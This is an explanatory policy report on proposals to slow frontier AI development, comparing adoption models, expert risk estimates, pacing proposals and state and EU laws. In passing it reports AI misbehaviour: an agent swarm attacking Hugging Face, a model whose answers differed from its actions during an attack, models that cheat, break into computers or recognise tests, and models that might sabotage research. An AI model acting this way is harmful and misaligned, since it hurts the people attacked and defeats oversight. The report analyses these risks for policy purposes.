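*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models a similar trade-off for a whole economy. It assumes that every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, but nobody knows whether or when this will become apparent. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The paper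 suggests, for example, that schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even if it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

In the model, people learn about the danger by waiting, because a disaster becomes less likely the longer nothing goes wrong. In one numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

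For each sector, a planner who wants the best outcome for society compares the extra output from switching to the new technology this year with the expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the long-run loss the sector would suffer if a disaster left it unable to switch back, multiplied by the chance of that happening this year. The chance starts at 0.5%, which is the 20% probability that a disaster is coming, times a 5% chance that it arrives in a given year, times a 50% chance that the sector can't switch back. As this chance falls and the new technology's advantage over the old grows, switching becomes worthwhile in more sectors, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

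Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

If the damage would be large, society should take longer to adopt a better technology, for two reasons. One is that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The other is that when benefits are growing fast, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of the total. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should instead lead to faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

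They also find that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early, because these companies bear only part of the damage. Companies may even adopt it for the wrong uses first. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. Governments therefore have a reason to intervene even when they and the companies agree on how likely a disaster is.

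The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve less weight than the reasoning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output, and that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes no benefit at first. They got the 20% probability by doubling a survey estimate of about 10% for existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters as well. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about all these values. Their model also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example, so it excludes the runaway acceleration that many supporters of limits fear.

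The model also covers only the use of AI, not its development. In it, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so the result supports introducing AI slowly into schools or power stations but is little help in deciding whether to slow the training of new models. If people can discover the dangers only by using the technology, some early use becomes worthwhile as an experiment. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility to future work.

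Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, favours rules that apply after harm has occurred, especially legal liability. In Gans's model, such rules work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability does not require anyone to identify the danger beforehand. But it deters a company only from harm that the company could pay for, and a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe could not compensate the victims. Liability therefore suits frequent, limited harms better than the rare and extreme ones behind most calls for limits.

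### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His warning was about future systems, and ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from existing models low.

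Other estimates differ greatly. Those in the table come from Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* and the JLW Newsletter (2026).

| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | Human extinction | 10% to 20% |
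| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 89 superforecasters | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, neural network pioneer | Human extinction | Below 0.01% |

The highest figure is at least 2,500 times the lowest, partly because people are estimating different things. A future that goes "really, really badly" need not involve extinction, and a catastrophe within 100 years is more likely than the same catastrophe within ten. But Hinton and LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, also disagree profoundly about the risk of extinction itself. LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate and that engineers will build firm safeguards into future systems.

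None of these numbers is based on a record of similar events. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but nobody has built a superintelligence. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such probabilities too poorly founded to base policy on. Axios adds that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone with no idea how an unprecedented technology will turn out may choose 10% because it sounds serious but not certain.

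The estimates also depend on what people do about the risk. Amodei argues that careful training, testing and laws can change the odds of disaster, so they are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Hubinger's figure is therefore partly a forecast of how companies and governments will behave. If such warnings led to effective limits and no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the estimate had been too high.

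Estimates of the risk also depend on which experts are asked. People who believe that AI could kill everyone are more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety, so a high estimate from a safety team is not surprising. Some readers suspected that Hubinger was promoting Anthropic shortly before it sold shares to the public, although Hinton and others had given similar figures for years. Neither AI specialists nor superforecasters have a record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters have better records on world events, but they underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI specialists did.

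Changes of mind may be more informative than the numbers. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. In September, Semafor reported that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is still an opinion, but general pessimism can't easily explain it.

These estimates don't fit directly into the waiting model, because they cover all AI over many years, while the model covers a single release. But they show how much the case for waiting depends on p. If the superforecasters' figure applied to the release in the example, waiting would never be worthwhile. If the surveyed researchers' median applied, waiting would be worthwhile as long as there was at least an 11% chance of learning the truth.

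A less demanding approach is to ask how high the risk would have to be for a delay to be worthwhile. If a delay has an even chance of settling the question in the example, it is worthwhile when p is above about 1.1%. A government then needs to judge only whether the risk is above that level, although these experts would disagree about that too. The weakness of the estimates doesn't favour either side of the debate, because a lack of good evidence undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%.

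### What would extra time teach?

Amodei's argument about timing is in effect a claim about q. In 2023, models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Amodei compares using them to study the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria", so on this view q was close to zero. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", which implies that q is now much higher.

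The replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project support the second half of the claim. Nobody could have discovered the gap between that model's answers and its actions by studying a 2023 chatbot that could not carry out a long attack. Anthropic's next models behaved better, which may also show that developers can fix such problems within months, although those models often suspected they were being tested.

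The first half of the claim is weaker, because lawmakers need time too, not just researchers. They could have used a pause in 2023 to set up incident reporting, hire technical staff and decide who had the power to stop a dangerous release, none of which required powerful models. Amodei can reply that governments probably wouldn't have used the time well, since the dangers were still hypothetical.

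The comparison with bacteria is also a problem for Amodei's present position. If researchers could learn almost nothing about the agents of 2026 from the models of 2023, they may learn little from today's agents about systems far more capable than people. Slowing down now is worthwhile only if today's models resemble the dangerous ones more closely than the 2023 models did. Today's models already cheat and break into computers, which is some evidence that they do. But as models get better at recognising tests, researchers learn less from each experiment about how the models behave in real use.

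Extra time can also be used to reduce the danger, which is the aim of alignment research. In the numerical example, the harm is 1,000, so lowering its probability by one percentage point reduces the expected harm by 10. A delay that causes a loss of 5 is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than half a percentage point. Reducing the danger in this way is closer to what Amodei has in mind than simply discovering whether a model is safe or dangerous.

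Estimates of how much time is needed differ. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that many years are needed, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Current proposals would provide much less time than even Amodei's year or two. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before allowing a new model to help build its successors, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

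A delay of many years needs a stronger justification than a short one. If the loss from each year of delay is 5 in the example, the loss over eight years is 40. At a 5% probability of harm, that delay would be worthwhile only if researchers had at least about an 89% chance of finding out by the end whether the model would cause harm. The case for a very long delay therefore depends on the risk being so high that, on present knowledge, releasing the model would be expected to do more harm than good. Most people who call for such a delay believe the risk is that high.

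*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Amodei's latest proposals amount to slowing to 85, when the driver should stop. Stopping is clearly right if the fog will lift. But if the driver can find the edge only by moving forward, the best choice may be to crawl. Amodei believes that researchers learn about the dangers of AI mainly by studying increasingly capable models. Häggström's supporters can answer that researchers are far from having learned all they can from existing models, so they could stop training stronger ones for some time and still learn a great deal.

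Slowing down would be most useful when models are capable enough to reveal the dangers but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It is hard to know when that is, because forecasts of particular abilities have a poor record. Slowing down too soon uses up political support and commercial advantage while teaching little, and the harm isn't prevented if the slowdown comes too late.

### Resilience instead of limits

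In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should instead respond to the same uncertainty by making society better able to withstand AI's harms, and should treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

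Austin ML Journal Club describes several recommended ways for governments to build resilience. They can protect democratic institutions and civil society, and develop the technical and policy skills that defenders will need. They can choose measures that would help however AI develops, and others suited to a future in which people stay in control of it. They can also fund research on AI's effects and monitor risks as they appear. Slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", meaning that AI should spread through the economy while society strengthens its defences.

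Bengio and colleagues don't recommend particular policies, but they also describe resilience as important because other safeguards will sometimes fail. Their examples include strengthening critical infrastructure and building tools to detect AI-generated content. Many of these measures don't require anyone to predict which model will cause harm. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker was a person or many AI agents.

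In the waiting model, resilience reduces H, the potential harm. If better defences cut H from 1,000 to 300, waiting at a 5% probability of harm is worthwhile only if q is above 50%, compared with 11% before. Strong enough defences would remove the case for waiting. The Hugging Face incident offers modest support for resilience, since the company disclosed the breach before OpenAI had found evidence that its own agents were responsible. An outsider's defences can therefore catch a problem that the developer has missed. But the damage was slight, so the incident doesn't show how well society would cope with a much more capable attacker.

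The main reply is that AI may not stay normal for long. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and that the resulting models will overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor think will hold AI back. The evidence so far is mixed. AI has had little measurable effect on employment or output across the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But agents now do a substantial share of the research work at leading AI companies, where the AI Futures Project expects progress to start accelerating.

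*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, also objects to the reasoning. It argues that even if the effects of AI are gradual at first, that doesn't show that they will stay gradual or that AI resembles earlier technologies. The essay still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. If AI is unusually powerful, it argues, countries have even more reason not to slow down their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks. Someone can therefore reject the idea that AI is normal without supporting limits.

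A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't apply to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Governments can regulate those harms without first settling the question of superintelligence.

Resilience helps least against the catastrophes that people fear most, because a society cannot recover from extinction or from a permanent loss of control over AI. Defences also take time to build. Hospitals and power companies often need years to replace vulnerable equipment. Amodei worries that by some time in 2027 a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If models improve as quickly as he fears, a government that chose resilience might still need to slow AI development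 to give defenders time to prepare.

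## What limits on the pace of development have been proposed?

Proposals range from bans on training runs that companies already carry out routinely to measures that would only prepare governments to slow development later. Any limit also needs a trigger, someone to enforce it and a condition for ending it, but few proposals specify all three.

### A draft treaty and a call for prohibition

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that prohibited training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitored smaller ones. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train (6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens), so the limit is less than twice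 that. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are about twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

AI capabilities would keep growing under a cap on compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to verify. This research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, since governments would have to decide which ideas in computer science people may pursue. Inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. The ban would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

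A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had organised a much shorter appeal. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Governments would lift the ban only when there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Companies could keep improving less capable models in the meantime.

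The appeal includes no test for when a developer must stop, which is a serious gap because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A company might build superintelligence by accident, or discover after release that better tools had made its model superintelligent. Supporters can reply that the appeal was meant to set a goal, which lawmakers could turn into a limit on compute or on tested abilities. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so a compute limit would need a wide safety margin, and would therefore block a lot of development that would never have produced superintelligence.

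### The 2023 pause letter and its aftermath

The open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If they did not agree to it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance with them.

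The letter called for a pause of at least six months. It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and reaching that confidence could have taken far longer.

No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later. Any company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals, and the letter's only solution to this was its appeal to governments. Most of the proposals from 2026 are attempts to solve this problem.

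### The AI Futures Project's plans

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes an international effort to control when developers may build AI above particular levels of capability. Countries would coordinate before any of them introduced serious rules at home. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest it may be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries later. They wrote their proposals in less than a week, after the AI company employees' letter of July 2026, and call them tentative. They offer four options, which they would mostly introduce in order of difficulty.

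The simplest proposed limit is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers, which would leave none for training. Lifland and colleagues see the halt as a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that let training resume.

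Under the next option, companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. It is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so auditors would check that companies published nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company would have little reason to put its best ideas for improving models into work that its competitors could read. The government would measure the capabilities of new models and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

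Instead of using these percentages, the government could limit which models companies use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

The most ambitious option is to limit the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. Even that would permit a lot of danger, since a constant 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). Under such a limit, companies could advance when they had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those were much less efficient. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system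 in principle, but the estimates would be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

They believe the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. This is most plausible for the complete halt, because an auditor only has to check that nobody is training a model. The other options need auditors who can follow how a company is using its chips and models day to day.

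### Amodei's three steps

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he rejected the view that the attack was one company's failure.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

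- **Embedded evaluators.** Evaluators inside every frontier company would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
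- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving the outside evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. This access doesn't itself slow development, but Amodei considers it essential because companies could not otherwise trust each other's promises. Coordination among companies would limit the pace, though he acknowledged that some forms of it would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The September plan set no maximum rate of progress and no date or condition for ending the limits.

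Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported two days later that other leaders from some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reproduced a post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Karpf counted Elon Musk among the supporters, and the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Parekh writes that the call was then ridiculed in Washington as a "hoax".

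This support was broad but committed companies to little. Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, and a company can agree that the industry should slow down without slowing down itself. Some of the later steps were more substantial. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The White House had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

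### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. According to Parekh, the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Three of the outline's five principles are mainly conditions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Several bills before Congress contain similar conditions.

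The remaining principles limit the pace directly. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, which Amodei considers harmless. But a model might also build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and that successor might do the same. He thinks models may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it. The law therefore has to draw a line between these two uses.

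His suggestion, which Lifland quotes at length, is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. An advantage of this rule is that regulators would not have to decide how much of a research project a human must do.

Research would continue with older models during the wait, so the overall delay would be smaller than the sum of the waiting periods. Suppose building each new model takes 120 days with the help of the first model, and each model makes research twice as fast as the one before. The table shows the day each model is finished.

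| Model | No waiting period | 60-day waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Third | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| Fourth | Day 210 | Day 270 |
| Fifth | Day 225 | Day 300 |

Every model since the second has had a 60-day wait, yet the fifth arrives only 75 days late. The interval between the last two models still doubles, from 15 days to 30, which gives evaluators more time when models are changing fastest.

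Lifland's much more detailed modelling gives similar results, with a delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research. The automation of nearly all office work would come about three and a half to five months later. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they come from a group whose *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. They also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

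Amodei's final principle is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. A company could proceed as soon as it met the safety standard for the next level, so the pace would depend on how strict the standards were and how fast safety research advanced. The limit would also depend on tests that reliably detect dangerous abilities.

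### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic will observe its own 14-day waiting period as an experiment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh adds that the company may still use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow. The company also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who have already moved.

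Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, a shorter restriction on every new model can slow progress more than a longer delay to a single training run.

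Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Parekh says the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic can still use unreleased models in its own research once the 14 days are over.

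Häggström, who wants development to stop, says the 14-day offer left him almost speechless. He imagines it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, six would add only 12 weeks. Lifland is less dismissive, partly because the experiment gives a company practice in a method that governments could later require for much longer periods.

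### OpenAI's limits based on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggested using pretraining loss to compare companies and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's measurements as a first step, although they show competitors how far OpenAI has got. Companies would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. None would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The companies would then set the next limit.

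Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If the measure uses natural logarithms, the model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 50%. He does not know what the abilities will be, and perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. A limit on loss is a reasonable way to deal with the unpredictability of individual abilities, because developers can usually tell before training whether a model will cross it. The limit also works the same way whether people or AI did the research behind the model.

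Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0, while the one that divides it into 140 has a loss per token of about 0.71 and so seems much closer to the limit. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

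A more basic problem is that loss does not reflect later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A company could stay within an agreed loss limit and still make its models far more capable through reinforcement learning. Pachocki's proposal would have to detect those gains through its "other measurements", which he has not yet specified.

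### A request for the option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter of July, is the mildest of the main proposals. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signatories say that companies and countries may need more time, but that competition discourages each of them from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow all frontier development. The letter sets no limit, trigger or deadline.

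When Stan (2026) reported on the letter in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 1,134 people had signed it, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked only for the option to slow down, which some coverage missed. For example, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a CNN report that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

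Some signatories want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, asked companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved. The modest wording let people with both views sign, so the number of signatures is evidence of support for preparing to slow down, not for any particular limit.

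### Why supporters of slowing down disagree about a pause

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown with China, along the lines of either Plan A or the draft treaty. Both men take the danger seriously and support embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and waiting periods, so their disagreement must come from other premises.

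The most important disagreement is over how much extra time alignment research needs, which Amodei puts at a year or two and Lifland at many years. Their estimates largely determine their views on an international agreement. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A country can use a lead of that size to work on safety without falling behind, but it can't slow down alone for many years and stay ahead. If Lifland is right about how long the research needs, an international deal is probably necessary.

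Lifland complains that Amodei hardly mentions such a deal in his November essay and seems to think American measures could make the risk very small. This is a little harsh, since the essay is about American law and repeats the September call for coordination with China. But Amodei doesn't explain what would happen if that coordination failed and a year or two wasn't enough.

They also disagree about how China would react to a pause. Amodei fears that a pause would let an authoritarian state build the most powerful AI first. Lifland expects it to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He and his colleagues also argue that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland's plan is for the United States to resume development,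 but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two would therefore agree more if negotiations with China clearly failed or if alignment research went badly.

The proposals also differ in whether they rely on someone being able to judge safety. Amodei's capability thresholds need a regulator to decide whether a company's safeguards match its model. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, since an auditor can measure that without judging whether a model is safe. A regulator who trusts a poor safety assessment may let a dangerous model through, while a cap on computing power also holds back harmless research and becomes less effective as researchers find more efficient methods. While safety tests remain as unreliable as they are now, the cap seems easier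 to enforce fairly.

Finally, Amodei and Lifland weigh the harm of delay differently. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view every year of a pause means deaths that AI might have prevented. Lifland's main aim is to prevent anyone from developing existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

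The writer Zvi Mowshowitz questions another premise, that Anthropic reduces the danger by competing at the frontier. Amodei thinks a successful, careful company leads its rivals to copy its safety practices, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so in his view their spread would not make up for the faster race. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same day that Amodei's September essay came out, which is some evidence that good practices spread but not that they would be enough.

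### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and dangerous research | 10^24 FLOP for training | Coalition led by the US and China | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risks |
| Superintelligence appeal, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
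| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of new models | More powerful than GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if they refuse | At least six months |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, 2026 | When developers may build more capable AI | Capability levels | Governments, by international agreement | No single date |
| Ideas for US rules, August 2026 | Frontier training, computing power, models used in research, or total risk | Depends on the option | US government and outside auditors | Stopgap for the halt; adjustable for the rest |
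| Waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve future ones | Significantly greater capabilities | US agency | 60 to 90 days per model at first |
| Capability thresholds, November 2026 | Training and deployment | Capability level without matching safety | US government | Until safety and security catch up |
| Common limits, November 2026 | Development past an agreed point | Loss and other measurements | Companies themselves | Until monitoring reaches a milestone |
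| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | None | None | Not applicable |

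## What conditions on testing and release exist, and which stricter ones are proposed?

No government has yet legally limited the pace of frontier AI development, but several have set conditions on it. Roughly from least to most strict, a developer may have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, test a model before release, allow outside audits, obtain approval, or accept liability for the harm its models cause. Each of these conditions is already law somewhere or soon will be.

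| Condition | Where it is law | US bills that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act |
| Report serious incidents | The same states; European Union | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act |
| Test before release | European Union; China | SAFE AI Act |
| Admit outside auditors | Illinois from 2028 | FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act |
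| Obtain approval | China, for services offered to the public | MONITOR Act |
| Accept liability | European Union from 9 December 2026, for defective products | SAFE AI Act |

The order is rough, because a thorough audit can require more of a company than a lenient approval process. Liability comes last because it can cost a developer far more than a fine, although it applies only after harm occurs.

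### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what they will do when a model becomes dangerously capable, and how they protect model weights from theft.

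The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

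All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An unreleased research model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so a law covering only released products would not have applied to that model.

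SB 53 doesn't set a required level of safety for models. A company may write a modest safety plan and later change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But if a large developer breaks its plan, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies some incentive to promise little.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to much the same companies as California's law. Both laws require developers to publish a framework, but New York's gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The much stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed that ban when they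 brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its plan. Without audits, outsiders learn this mainly from the company itself or from employees who speak up.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws by requiring developers to test their most powerful models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Every provider must document its model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish their models' weights under an open licence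 are exempt from some of this paperwork.

The stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

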